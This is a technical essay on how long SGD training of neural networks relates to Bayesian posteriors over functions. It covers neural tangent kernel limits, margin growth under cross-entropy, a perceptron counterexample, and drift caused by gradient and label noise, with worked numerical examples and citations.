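Training to convergence can take a long time, because patterns with small eigenvalues decay slowly. In practice the predictions may settle much earlier. In *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Lin, Antorán and colleagues (2023) used SGD to draw samples from Gaussian process posteriors on large data sets. SGD often gave accurate predictions even when it did not converge quickly, and its predictive distribution was close to the true posterior both where data were plentiful and far from any data.

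### Training every layer

When all the layers train, K is still the covariance of the random initial outputs, but Θ controls the corrections that training makes to them. The distribution of outputs again converges, and substituting c_∞(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ into the mean and variance gives its limit. This limit is generally not the NNGP posterior. Lee and colleagues state that it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, except possibly when Θ is a multiple of K, as in a network with no nonlinearity and no bias terms. If the initial outputs had covariance Θ instead of K, the limit would be an exact posterior with Θ as the prior covariance, but ordinary initialisation does not give them that covariance.

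The one-example problem shows the size of the difference. The network has no bias terms and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. The prior variances are still 1 and the covariance is still 0.8. Lee and colleagues' kernel formulas give a coefficient of 0.70 at the end of training, compared with 0.80 in the last-layer case. The test output ends with mean 0.70 and variance 0.37, so the probability of a positive label is 0.87 instead of 0.91. Halfway through the fit, that probability is 0.68 instead of 0.71.

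More training cannot close this gap, because at 0.87 the network already fits its example perfectly and the gradient is zero. The final variance is 1 − 1.6c + c² for a coefficient c, and it is lowest at c = 0.8, the coefficient given by Bayes' rule. Training every layer therefore gives a larger variance than the noise-free posterior, as well as a different mean. With more training data, too, the final variance on any single test input is never below that of the noise-free posterior. In their experiment with 100 networks, Lee and colleagues found that the NNGP's predictions were similar to those at the end of training, but noticeably different.

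Even in this idealised setting, the Bayesian account is only approximately right about fully trained networks. The error is bounded, however, because both distributions are Gaussian with fixed means and variances. The distance between them depends on how much Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ differs from K(x, X) K⁻¹.

### Noise variance as a setting for training length

P_B does not include training time, but its squared-loss version includes a noise variance σ², and lowering σ² has a similar effect to training for longer. With noise, the posterior mean no longer has to match the targets exactly. It fits a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of a label pattern with eigenvalue λ, while gradient flow in the last-layer case fits a fraction 1 − e^(−ηλt) of it. Both fractions are near 1 for large eigenvalues and near 0 for small ones. Mingard and colleagues chose σ² = 0.002 to simulate SGD reaching a small squared loss.

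Statisticians know the same relationship as the link between early stopping and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty parameter corresponds to σ². In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compared ridge regression with gradient flow started at zero, setting the training time to one over the penalty. They proved that the expected squared error of the coefficients under gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that under ridge. When each method uses its own best setting, the ratio of gradient flow's error to ridge's, with both errors averaged over possible true coefficients, lies between 1 and 1.22.

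By this conversion, a noise variance of 0.002 corresponds to ηt = 500. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.02 would then be 91% fitted under the posterior and over 99.9% fitted under gradient flow. At an eigenvalue of 0.002 the figures are 50% and 63%, and at 0.0002 both are about 9%. No conversion makes the two curves agree exactly. However, Ali and colleagues show that stopping at any time t is equivalent to solving a least-squares problem with some quadratic penalty. The penalty is heavier in directions in which the data vary little, and weakens as t grows. Since a quadratic penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, one could call the early-stopped estimate Bayesian, but its prior would depend on the training inputs and the stopping time.

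These results concern a single estimate from a fixed start. The spread over random starts behaves differently. In the one-example problem, the posterior with a noise variance of 1 and last-layer training stopped at a = 0.5 both give a mean of 0.4. But the posterior has a variance of 0.68 and a 0.69 probability of a positive label, while the stopped networks have a variance of 0.52 and a probability of 0.71. The stopped networks vary less because they are all trained towards the same target. To draw from a posterior with noise, *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses two things that ordinary training lacks, fresh random noise in the fitting problem for every draw and a penalty on weights for moving away from their random start.

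In this example, the difference is negligible at a noise variance of 0.002, where the posterior still gives 0.91. It could matter for a large training set, because the kernel may then have many eigenvalues of around 0.002 or less. In the main comparison on handwritten digits, noise this low corresponds to a longer run than the SGD runs of Mingard and colleagues, who stopped training when the network first fitted the training data.

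### The NTK on handwritten digits

Mingard and colleagues also used the NTK to generate functions for their odd-and-even digit task. It matched SGD less well than the NNGP did, even though the NTK is a theory of gradient descent and the NNGP contains no optimiser. The functions found in ten million NTK draws accounted for 77.5% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 65.8% of SGD's. In the main comparison, one million NNGP draws had covered nearly all of SGD's probability.

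Some functions that SGD and the NNGP produced fairly often never appeared in the NTK sample, although every function in the NTK sample also appeared in the other two. The NTK sample was concentrated on a smaller set of functions, particularly one with two errors. The mean error did not reveal this difference, since the NTK's 1.69% lay between the figures for the NNGP and SGD. On this task, there was no sign that the NTK, a theory of gradient descent, favours functions that random sampling misses.

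Mingard and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that the infinitely small learning rate may be responsible. The variance formula makes the result more puzzling. If the NTK draws came from the end of training, each test output should have had at least as much spread as under the noise-free NNGP posterior, and more spread tends to produce more functions. The narrower set of functions could arise if the NTK's mean outputs lay further from zero, so that fewer labels flipped, or if the noise variance of 0.002 widened the NNGP's spread. Stopping time is another possible explanation, because SGD stopped at the first fit. Evaluating the NTK formulas at the value of t where SGD typically first reaches zero error would test this.

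### What the limit leaves out

The most important omission is feature learning, the change during training in how the hidden layers represent inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe one definition, under which feature learning occurs when training changes the correlations between a hidden layer's outputs on different inputs. Those correlations stay fixed in the infinitely wide network but change in a finite one, and the NTK changes with them. The coefficients c_t(x) then depend on the path of training, and a function that the initial kernel made improbable may become easier to reach.

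Infinite width does not by itself rule out feature learning. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) cites work on other ways of scaling a network with its width, some of which preserve feature learning in the limit. The kernel is fixed under the scaling that Lee and colleagues study.

How much the omission matters depends on the network and the task. Lee and colleagues trained networks of various widths n on 128 images of digits for 131,072 steps, and the relative change in the kernel shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. The linear model approximated the network less accurately with more training data, but widening the network could offset this. They also cite earlier work in which many infinitely wide fully connected networks performed at least as well as their finite versions, while finite convolutional networks without pooling outperformed infinite ones. *Kernel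 Reboot* (2026), a study of networks that represent individual images, notes that the infinite-width NTK can perform quite poorly compared with finite networks, and attributes this to the NTK's fixed features.

Methods from physics can be used to correct the infinite-width limit for networks of finite width. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, expand the network's statistics in powers of 1/n, where the first correction already includes changes to the kernel. Their corrected averages of K and Θ matched those of randomly drawn networks at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU networks, the average of Θ(x, x) needs no correction, but the average of Θ for two different inputs does. These checks cover networks before training. The diagrams also give the extra quantities needed to correct the training dynamics, but a calculation of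 P_t for a finite network over a long run would have to carry those corrections forward in time.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues consider feature learning a second-order matter for the Bayesian account. They argue that networks in the kernel limit generalise without learning features, even though they too could memorise their data, so the basic explanation of generalisation is unlikely to depend on feature learning. This is a reasonable argument about why networks generalise at all, but it does not settle whether long training changes the probabilities of particular functions.

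A change in features during training would not by itself count against the Bayesian account either. Mingard, Rees and colleagues note that finite Bayesian networks also learn features, because keeping only the random draws that fit the data also selects for certain hidden representations. An overtrained network could therefore move away from the NNGP while moving closer to the true P_B for its own width. Testing whether it does would require an estimate of P_B that does not rely on infinite width.

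The settling described by the formulas also depends on squared loss, which gives every output a finite target. Lee and colleagues observed that, late in training with cross-entropy, some outputs grew indefinitely.

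## How long training enlarges the margin

Those outputs keep growing because the slope of the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. In a two-class task, the slope is −1/(1 + e^z) for an example whose output favours the correct label with strength z. At z = 2 the slope is −0.12, and at z = 10 it is −0.000045. Each further step has a smaller effect, but it always pushes towards a larger output.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training can enlarge its outputs by scaling up all its weights, which in many networks changes no predicted labels. In these networks, the labels change only if training also changes the weights relative to one another, which turns the weight vector. For linear classifiers, a theorem gives the direction in which it turns.

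### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x, where w is its weight vector. If y_n = ±1 is the correct label of training example x_n, the margin is

min_n y_n (w·x_n) / ‖w‖

When all the examples are correct, this is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest one. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied data that some linear classifier can separate without errors. They proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy, from any starting point and with a small enough learning rate, follows

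w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example an output of at least 1 in favour of its label, and it points in the direction with the largest margin. For almost all data sets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so it makes up less of the weight vector as ln t grows. The weight vector's direction therefore approaches that of ŵ, at a rate of about 1/ln t.

The margin grows logarithmically with training time because the slope of the loss shrinks as the margin grows. For large outputs, cross-entropy is almost the same as the exponential loss e^(−z). With a single weight w and one training example x = 1, gradient flow on that loss obeys dw/dt = e^(−w), whose solution is w(t) = ln(t + e^(w(0))). Once t is much larger than e^(w(0)), the starting weight has little effect.

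Training moves toward the largest margin because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its output grows. Suppose one example has an output of 1 per unit of weight length and another has 1.5. When the weight vector has length 10, the first example contributes e^5, or about 150, times as much as the second. At length 20 the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, still affect the direction of the weights, and the weight vector becomes a combination of them, which is the mathematical condition for the largest margin.

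A two-weight example shows how slowly training can enlarge the margin. All ten training examples have length 1 and a positive label, but nine are identical copies at 0 degrees and the tenth is at 90 degrees. Repeated examples don't affect the margin, so the direction with the largest margin is 45 degrees. Under the exponential loss, the two weights approach ln(9t) and ln t, where t is the training time. The weight vector points at 37.2 degrees when t is 1,000, at 40.8 degrees when t is a million, and at 42.8 degrees when t is 10^12. Squaring the training time only about halves the remaining angle. The model would label a test input at −48 degrees positive until the weight vector passed 42 degrees, at t ≈ 4 × 10^8, and negative after that. By then the total training loss would be about five billionths.

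Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR10 for 4,000 epochs.

| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The validation loss rose because the outputs on misclassified images grew along with the others, and cross-entropy penalises a confident mistake more heavily than an uncertain one. Someone who stopped training when the validation loss began to rise would have missed the later fall in errors. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 the validation error fell by only 0.02 percentage points, but the function may still have changed, since new mistakes and new corrections cancel in an error rate.

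The limit depends on the loss and the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work in which losses with heavier tails than the exponential did not lead to the largest margin. Adding momentum to gradient descent or using random batches left the limit unchanged, but Adam had not reached the direction with the largest margin after two million epochs on a small artificial data set. Other follow-up work found that the limit for Adagrad can depend on the starting weights and the step size, so even in a linear classifier, different Adagrad runs can converge to different functions. The 64-epoch overtraining experiments all used adaptive optimisers of this kind, so the theorem for gradient descent does not predict their limits.

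### Deep networks

The theorem extends to deep networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies every output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. The normalised margin divides out the effect of scale:

γ(θ) = min_n y_n f_θ(x_n) / ‖θ‖^L

Here f_θ(x_n) is the network's output on training example x_n. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that a smoothed version of this margin never falls once the training loss is below a threshold. The gap between the smoothed and true margins shrinks as training continues, so the true margin trends upwards, although it may dip briefly. The outputs grow roughly like ln t, as in the linear case.

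The threshold is stricter than requiring zero training error. For cross-entropy, the loss summed over all the training examples must be below ln 2, or about 0.69. With 10,000 examples, the average loss must therefore be below 0.00007, whereas a two-class network can reach zero training error with an average loss thousands of times higher. The CIFAR10 network had a training loss of 0.00003 at epoch 4,000. If that is an average over the usual 50,000 training images, the total was 1.5, still above the threshold. The margin may well grow before the loss reaches the threshold, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

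Lyu and Li measured the growth by training convolutional networks on handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin kept rising but reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. Since 10,000 epochs at a constant rate produced less than a sixth of a margin the network could attain, we can learn little about the limit from 64 extra epochs.

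The theorem also guarantees less about the limit than its linear counterpart. Lyu and Li show that the weights approach stationary points of the margin problem, which satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum. In a linear classifier, only the direction with the largest margin satisfies these conditions. A deep network can have many stationary points with different margins, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent doesn't reach the one with the largest margin. Training from different starting weights may therefore produce different functions.

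For smooth networks, a corollary shows that the network at each limit point is the largest-margin classifier for the kernel defined by its gradients there. Each kernel has only one such classifier, so two runs can end on different functions only if they have learned different features.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that under gradient flow the weights of a homogeneous network converge in direction, rather than turning forever, once the loss is below the same threshold. Their proof requires a technical condition that common layers such as ReLU satisfy. Without this condition the direction can circle endlessly, as it does for a known function.

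For the optimiser distribution P_t(f|S), this means each such run eventually settles on one function, unless its limit puts a test input exactly on the decision boundary. The theorems do not connect the size of a function's basin of attraction to its parameter volume.

As it settles, a network can still move a long way from where it first fitted the data. Ji and Telgarsky trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on simple artificial data. Its decision regions kept changing after it first classified every example correctly, and despite the network's width, they did not end up close to those of the largest-margin classifier for the NTK. The infinite-width formulas for squared loss therefore cannot be relied on to describe long training with cross-entropy.

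### Near the edge of the zero-error region

The shell argument from the 2020 forum discussion implies that a random draw and a newly fitted network should both lie near the edge of the zero-error region, so overtraining should change little. In a homogeneous network, however, only the direction of the weight vector matters, and the region is an unbounded cone. Doubling all the weights increases the network's ordinary distance from the edge but leaves its function and normalised margin unchanged. Depth within the region therefore has to mean the normalised margin for the shell argument to apply.

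Consider a linear classifier with 100 weights and 100 training examples of equal length, each along a different axis. Whether an example is classified correctly depends only on the sign of one weight, so the zero-error region contains every weight vector with the right 100 signs. The margin is proportional to the size of the smallest weight divided by the length of the weight vector, so it is largest when all the weights have the same size. In a random draw from the region, the smallest weight is typically about 1% of the root-mean-square weight, which gives a margin of about 1% of the maximum. Fewer than one draw in 10^20 has at least half the maximum margin.

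The first part of the argument holds in this test. Random draws lie very close to the edge, and so does a run that has just fitted its last example. But gradient flow then moves away from the edge. With standard Gaussian starting weights and the exponential loss, each weight (counted as positive when its sign is correct) follows ln(t + e^(w(0))). The last sign typically becomes correct at t ≈ 0.9. By t = 9, the margin exceeds 90% of the maximum, so the run has reached a set of directions that random sampling would essentially never find. The symmetry of the examples makes the margin grow unusually quickly.

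So the concentration of volume near the edge cannot explain why overtraining changes little. If anything, it suggests that overtrained weights are very unusual among random draws, but unusual weights can still express a common function. In the example, a test input with positive coordinates gets a positive label everywhere in the zero-error region, including its centre. Overtraining's effect on P_t depends on how the cells for different test labels divide the region, which the total volume near the centre does not determine.

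### The perceptron as a counterexample

A linear classifier, which physicists call a perceptron, nevertheless shows that P_t and P_B are not exactly equal at all training times. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy makes the classifier's weights converge to the same direction in every run. Unless that direction puts a test input exactly on the boundary, P_t(f|S) rises to 1 for one function and falls to 0 for all others, while P_B stays spread over every function that fits the data.

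Statistical physicists have calculated how this affects accuracy. In their standard problem, a "teacher" perceptron with random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" learns from α examples per weight. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) gives the errors for very large networks when α is also large, citing earlier work.

| Student | Error on new inputs |
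|---|---|
| One random draw from the zero-error region | 0.625/α |
| The largest-margin solution | 0.5005/α |
| A majority vote of many random draws | 0.442/α |

No method can do better than the vote on this problem. Physicists first obtained these constants with the replica method, which is not rigorous. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, by Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), confirms two of them, 0.500 for the largest margin and 0.4417 for the vote, using formulas that have been proved. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proves the formula for the vote.

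Long training thus gives an error about 20% lower than that of a random draw, which closes about two thirds of the gap to the optimum. This difference is small on a logarithmic scale, but the two distributions differ much more than their errors do. The teacher is itself a random perceptron that fits the data, so two draws from the posterior disagree with each other as often as either disagrees with the teacher. With 100 examples per weight, two draws disagree on about six of every 1,000 inputs, while two fully trained perceptrons disagree on none.

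The same symmetry explains the advantage of the vote. Scale all the weight vectors to length 1, and let R be the cosine of the angle between a random draw and the teacher. By symmetry, two draws also have cosine R with each other. The average of many draws has length √R, so its cosine with the teacher is R/√R = √R. The error is proportional to the angle, and for small angles, taking the square root of the cosine divides the angle by √2, so 0.625 becomes 0.625/√2 ≈ 0.442.

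Buhot and colleagues also found that the posterior average lies close to the boundary of the zero-error region, while the largest-margin solution is at the centre. They call this surprising and suggest that the region may be far from spherical. Long training finds the largest-margin solution, which is therefore a different classifier from the posterior average.

The end point of training may not be the best place to stop. Aubin and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to the cross-entropy loss. With the best penalty for each α, the error came within about 0.00001 of the optimum and was lower than that of the largest-margin solution. That solution is the limit as the penalty goes to zero. Lyu and Li cite work showing that gradient descent on linear classifiers stays close to the path of solutions obtained by gradually weakening the penalty. A run may therefore pass near a better classifier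 before it reaches the largest margin.

The perceptron differs in two ways from the networks that the Bayesian account is meant to explain. The constants hold when examples far outnumber weights, but overparameterised networks have more weights than examples. The teacher also comes from the student's own prior, so the prior is ideal for the task. Literal equality still fails despite these differences, because the theorem about the limit of training covers any separable data and any number of weights.

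### A vote instead of a draw

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that a long-trained network still reflects the posterior, but as its average instead of as a random draw. Bernstein, Farhang and Yue (2021), in *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine*, develop this idea. A Bayes point machine is a single classifier that approximates the majority vote of a whole posterior. The vote takes the sign of each network's output and then averages the signs. The Bayes point machine averages the outputs first and then takes the sign:

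sign E[sign f(x)] ≈ sign E[f(x)]

For the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network, the averaged output is a kernel interpolator, which is the smoothest function, as measured by the kernel, that takes given values on the training inputs. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) traces this observation to work by Seeger. Bernstein and colleagues add that a large margin makes the random part of the network's output negligible. If the network must output γ times each label, its mean output on a test input grows in proportion to γ while the spread stays the same.

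In the earlier problem with one training example and a covariance of 0.8, the test output has mean 0.8γ and standard deviation 0.6. The probability of a positive test label is 0.91 at γ = 1, 0.996 at γ = 2 and over 0.9999 at γ = 3. Guess and Check gives 0.80 regardless of γ. A network with a large margin therefore almost always predicts the label that four fifths of the posterior gives, so its predictions no longer show how large that majority is.

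This reply also keeps part of the Bayesian explanation of generalisation. For classifiers that are linear in fixed features, Bernstein and colleagues use the geometric result that any flat cut through a convex body leaves at least 1/e of its volume, about 37%, on the side containing the centre of mass. If the average classifier mislabels an input, at least that fraction of the posterior draws must mislabel it too, so the average makes at most e ≈ 2.7 times as many errors as a random draw. Since the prior probability of the training labels, P(S), limits the error of random draws, it also limits the error of the average.

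The guarantee is weak in practice. In an experiment on odd and even digits, the bound for random draws was informative, but multiplying it by e made it uninformative. The measured errors were much lower than either bound. A kernel interpolator had almost exactly the same test error as the vote of 100,000 draws from a Gaussian process, and both clearly outperformed individual draws.

Bernstein and colleagues then tested finite networks with seven layers of 1,000 units. They trained 501 networks to fit small random targets with the correct signs, and a single network to fit targets of ±100. The single network's test error closely matched that of the 501 networks' majority vote, and was lower than their average error. This supports the idea that networks with a large margin behave like votes. However, they set the margin by changing the targets rather than by training for longer. The 501 voters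 also came from an optimiser, so the experiment does not compare the large-margin network with a vote of networks drawn from P_B. The single network and the vote could also have made errors on different inputs, even though their error rates matched.

Long training with cross-entropy also ends at a slightly different solution from the one in this theory. A kernel interpolator gives every training example an output of the same strength, whereas the largest-margin solution gives every example at least a minimum strength, which easy examples can exceed. The two solutions are the same when every example is a support vector. In the perceptron problem, where most examples are not support vectors, the largest-margin solution only approximates the vote.

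If long-trained networks do approximate the vote, overtraining may favour probable functions, contrary to the forum hypothesis that it favours improbable ones. Suppose that the posterior gives the majority label with probability 0.99 on each test input, independently of the others. The list of all the majority labels is then the most probable list. On 100 inputs its P_B is 0.37, so training that always ends on this list raises its probability by a factor of less than three. On 10,000 inputs its P_B is only about 2 × 10^(−44), so the same training raises its probability by more than 43 orders of magnitude. This result depends on independence. In the circle example with two test inputs, the labels are strongly dependent, and the central function has the majority label on each input but the lowest P_B of the three.

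## How gradient noise moves a network after the loss reaches zero

Margin growth comes from the average gradient and does not require randomness. But each SGD step uses only a small batch of examples, so its gradient differs from the average by a random amount, called gradient noise. This noise can move the weights even where the average gradient is almost zero. Whether it moves the network towards the Bayesian posterior depends on the form of the noise.

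### Uniform noise

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction and at every point. With very small steps, the weights follow

dθ = −∇C(θ) dt + √(2T) dW

Here C is the cost summed over all training examples, dW is a standard random increment, and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. As t grows, the probability density of the weights approaches

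p(θ) ∝ e^(−C(θ)/T)

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, explain the link to Bayes' rule. If C is the cross-entropy plus a penalty λ‖θ‖²/2, then e^(−C) is the likelihood of the training labels times a Gaussian prior, so the long-run density at T = 1 is the posterior over weights. Mingard and colleagues doubted this steady-state argument for SGD, but it is correct for Langevin dynamics, where a long enough run samples the posterior from any starting point.

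That posterior differs somewhat from P_B, which treats all weights with zero training error alike. Suppose two networks classify all 10,000 training examples correctly, with average losses of 0.0001 and 0.001. Their summed losses are 1 and 10, so the likelihood favours the first by a factor of e^9, or about 8,000.

The weights of a homogeneous network also need a penalty on their size to have a long-run distribution. Without it, the zero-error region is an unbounded cone on which the loss approaches zero, so e^(−C/T) has an infinite integral and cannot be normalised into a probability density.

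Even with the penalty, the weights may take very long to reach their final distribution. For a single weight with objective κθ²/2, starting at zero, the variance after time t is (T/κ)(1 − e^(−2κt)), so directions with little curvature take longest to reach their final spread. Barriers cause longer delays, because the time needed to cross one typically grows exponentially with its height divided by T. With 10,000 examples, a barrier that raises the average loss by only 0.002 raises the summed loss by 20. At T = 1, that multiplies the crossing time by roughly e^20, or about 500 million. If the zero-error region is mostly flat and connected, as Valle Pérez and colleagues suggested, a run may be able to go around such barriers.

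### The noise in SGD

For squared loss, the gradient on example n is (f(x_n) − y_n)∇f(x_n), the network's error on that example times the gradient of its output. Batch noise is a random mixture of these gradients, which limits its direction and size.

Batch noise from a training set of 10,000 examples spans fewer than 10,000 independent directions. The main network of Mingard and colleagues has about 1.85 million weights, so this noise reaches at most about 0.5% of its weight space's dimensions. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) measured the noise in trained networks in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* and found it in only about 1% of the dimensions. They proved that SGD still minimises an average potential plus a term that rewards spread, as a Bayesian approximation would. But the potential equals the training loss only if the noise is the same in every direction. When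 the noise is uneven, the most likely paths of the weights run in loops instead of settling into a random walk around a minimum.

Smith and Le derive a noise scale of η(N/B − 1), where η is the learning rate, N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. With 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.01, the scale is 3.1 for batches of 32 and 0.19 for batches of 512. SGD would be Langevin dynamics with a temperature proportional to this scale if the covariance of the example gradients were uniform and constant, but Smith and Le note that the covariance is neither.

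Near a single minimum, one can calculate how much the unevenness matters. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, assumed a quadratic loss and constant noise in every direction. SGD with a constant learning rate then settles into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum, and the learning rate that brings it closest to the posterior is

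η* = 2B/(N c̄)

where c̄ is the average variance of the example gradients per weight. Suppose there are two weights, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along the axes of the loss. At the best learning rate, SGD's spread is 1.8 times the posterior variance in one direction and 0.2 times in the other. More training does not correct this, because the distribution has already settled. Mandt and colleagues show that rescaling the steps by the inverse of the noise covariance would give exact posterior samples, but ordinary SGD doesn't do that. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives a corrected formula for learning rates that are not small.

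The formula gives no sensible value for a network that fits every example exactly, because each error is then zero, so each example's gradient is zero, which makes c̄ zero and η* infinite. SGD stops moving, however wide the posterior is. With cross-entropy the errors never reach zero, but the noise fades as the outputs grow.

In practice, the noise may not fade completely. Chaudhari and Soatto found that the spectrum of the noise (its strength in each direction) hardly changed during training. A penalty on large weights can also leave some noise by keeping the network from fitting the training data exactly.

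### Drift under label noise

The theory of how weights move after a perfect fit is clearest when the noise persists. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) added a fresh random error to the training label at every step. The network can never fit these changing labels, so the weights keep jittering around the fitted set, which contains all weights that fit the true labels exactly. By contrast, Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the labels once, before training. A network can memorise fixed wrong labels, and the noise then fades as usual.

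Jitter produces a steady drift when the loss is steeper in some places than in others. Let s be the position along the fitted set and n the distance from it, and suppose that the loss nearby is

½ h(s) n²

where h(s) is the curvature. The slope in the s direction is ½h′(s)n². This points the same way whether n is positive or negative, so the jitter does not cancel out, and gradient descent moves the network towards smaller h. With label errors of ±δ, n² averages about ηδ²/2, and each step moves s by about

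−η²δ² h′(s)/4

The drift therefore needs a number of steps of order 1/η² to cover a fixed distance.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, proved this for general models in the limit of small learning rates. The role of h is played by the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace adds up the curvature in all directions. On the fitted set, with the loss ½(f − y)², it equals the average squared length of ∇f over the training examples. Blanc and colleagues had identified this quantity by a local analysis valid for only η^(−1.6) steps, and *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) derives the same quantity for label noise in general networks.

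Blanc and colleagues saw the slow second phase in experiments. They fitted networks with one hidden layer to 12 points on a line. Training without label noise stopped at curves that differed from run to run, while training with it produced simpler curves that joined the points almost by straight lines. In one comparison, the length of the curve settled at about 5.2 without label noise and, long after the training loss had approached zero, at about 4.3 with it. They also tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. Training soon fitted the measurements with or without label noise, but only training with label noise brought the test error to zero, on a time scale proportional to 1/η².

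Label noise can also remove the restriction to fixed features that makes infinitely wide networks easy to analyse. Li and colleagues studied a linear model parameterised by squared weights, with only κ of the d true coefficients nonzero. If noise-free training starts in the fixed-kernel regime, its expected test loss is at least 1 − n/d times the squared length of the true coefficients, where n is the number of examples. With 100 examples and 1,000 coefficients, training misses at least 90% of the signal. Label noise moves the network out of that regime, and so away from the infinite-width prediction, which lets it recover the true coefficients from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d.

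Uniform noise has a gentler effect because it moves the weights less far from the fitted set where the curvature is larger. The average of n² is proportional to 1/h, so the pull along the set depends on the slope of ln h instead of the slope of h. In many dimensions, ln h becomes the logarithm of the determinant, which is the product of the nonzero curvatures. Uniform noise also has a component along the fitted set, so the network keeps wandering instead of settling at the flattest point.

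Label noise favours fits with a small trace, but these do not always have a large parameter volume. In the usual Gaussian approximation, the volume around a fit is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant. Suppose one fit has curvatures of 100 and 1, and another has 50 and 4. The traces are 101 and 54, so label noise favours the second fit. The determinants are 100 and 200, so the first fit has more volume by a factor of about 1.4.

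### A model with two weights

The difference between drift and posterior shows up in the model

f(x) = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂

with a single training example x = (1, 2) and target 2. Write b₁ and b₂ for the squared weights. The model fits the example when b₁ + 2b₂ = 2, which is a line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 1). On this segment the trace of the Hessian is

4b₁ + 16b₂ = 8 + 8b₂

It is smallest at (2, 0), so label noise drives almost every run there.

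Each training step multiplies u₁ by 1 − 2ηe and u₂ by 1 − 4ηe, where e is the current error including the label noise. With a learning rate of 0.01 and label errors of ±1, the noise changes u₁ by 2% and u₂ by 4%. An increase followed by an equal percentage decrease leaves u₁ at 0.9996 of its starting value and u₂ at 0.9984, so u₂ loses four times as large a share. The gradient then raises both weights to restore the fit, but u₂ grows only twice as fast as u₁ in percentage terms, so over many rounds u₂ shrinks towards zero.

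For the posterior, draw both weights from a standard Gaussian and keep only exact fits. The density of b₂ is then proportional to

e^(b₂/2) / √(b₂(1 − b₂))

which covers the whole segment from 0 to 1. Now take the test input (1, −2), with the sign of the output as its label. The output is 2 − 4b₂, which is positive when b₂ is below one half. The posterior probability of a positive label is 0.42. Noise-free gradient flow from the same Gaussian starts keeps the ratio b₂/b₁² constant and gives 0.37. Long training with label noise gives 1.

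Noise-free training ends fairly close to the posterior, but the drift then moves every run to the less likely label, which has a posterior probability of 0.42 against 0.58 for the other. This small difference compounds over many labels. In 100 independent copies of the problem, the drift makes all 100 test labels positive. That list has a posterior probability of about 3 × 10^(−38), more than 10^13 times lower than that of the most likely list.

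However, the drift does not always favour unlikely functions. For the test input (1, −1), a positive label has a posterior probability of 0.53, and the drift selects this more probable label. The drift lowers the trace, and whether this favours functions that are probable under P_B depends on the test inputs. The drift can therefore produce the outcome the forum hypothesis predicts, but it gives no reason to expect that outcome in general.

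### Steps needed for the drift

Going by the learning rate alone, the overtraining runs of Mingard and colleagues seem long enough for this effect at a rate of 0.01, where 1/η² is 10,000 steps, but too short at 0.001, where it is a million. Sixty-four epochs over 10,000 examples take about 20,000 steps with batches of 32, or about 5,000 with batches of 128.

The strength of the noise matters just as much. In the two-weight model, the drift takes about 0.45/(η²δ²) steps to reduce b₂ from 0.5 to 0.05, where η is the learning rate and δ is the size of the label errors. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is 4,500 steps with errors of ±1 and 450,000 with errors of ±0.1. With errors of 0.045, the tolerance Mingard and colleagues used in their squared-loss posterior, it would take about 2.2 million steps, or about 7,000 epochs with batches of 32.

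These figures assume that the noise persists. In ordinary training the noise comes from the network's remaining errors, and the drift's speed is proportional to the squares of those errors. If the squared errors halve with each epoch, all later epochs together add no more drift than the first. The limit theorem of Li and colleagues gives no drift when the batch noise is zero on the whole fitted set. For the exponential loss, the slope falls roughly as 1/t and the noise variance as 1/t², so the total drift is again finite, although the margin keeps growing.

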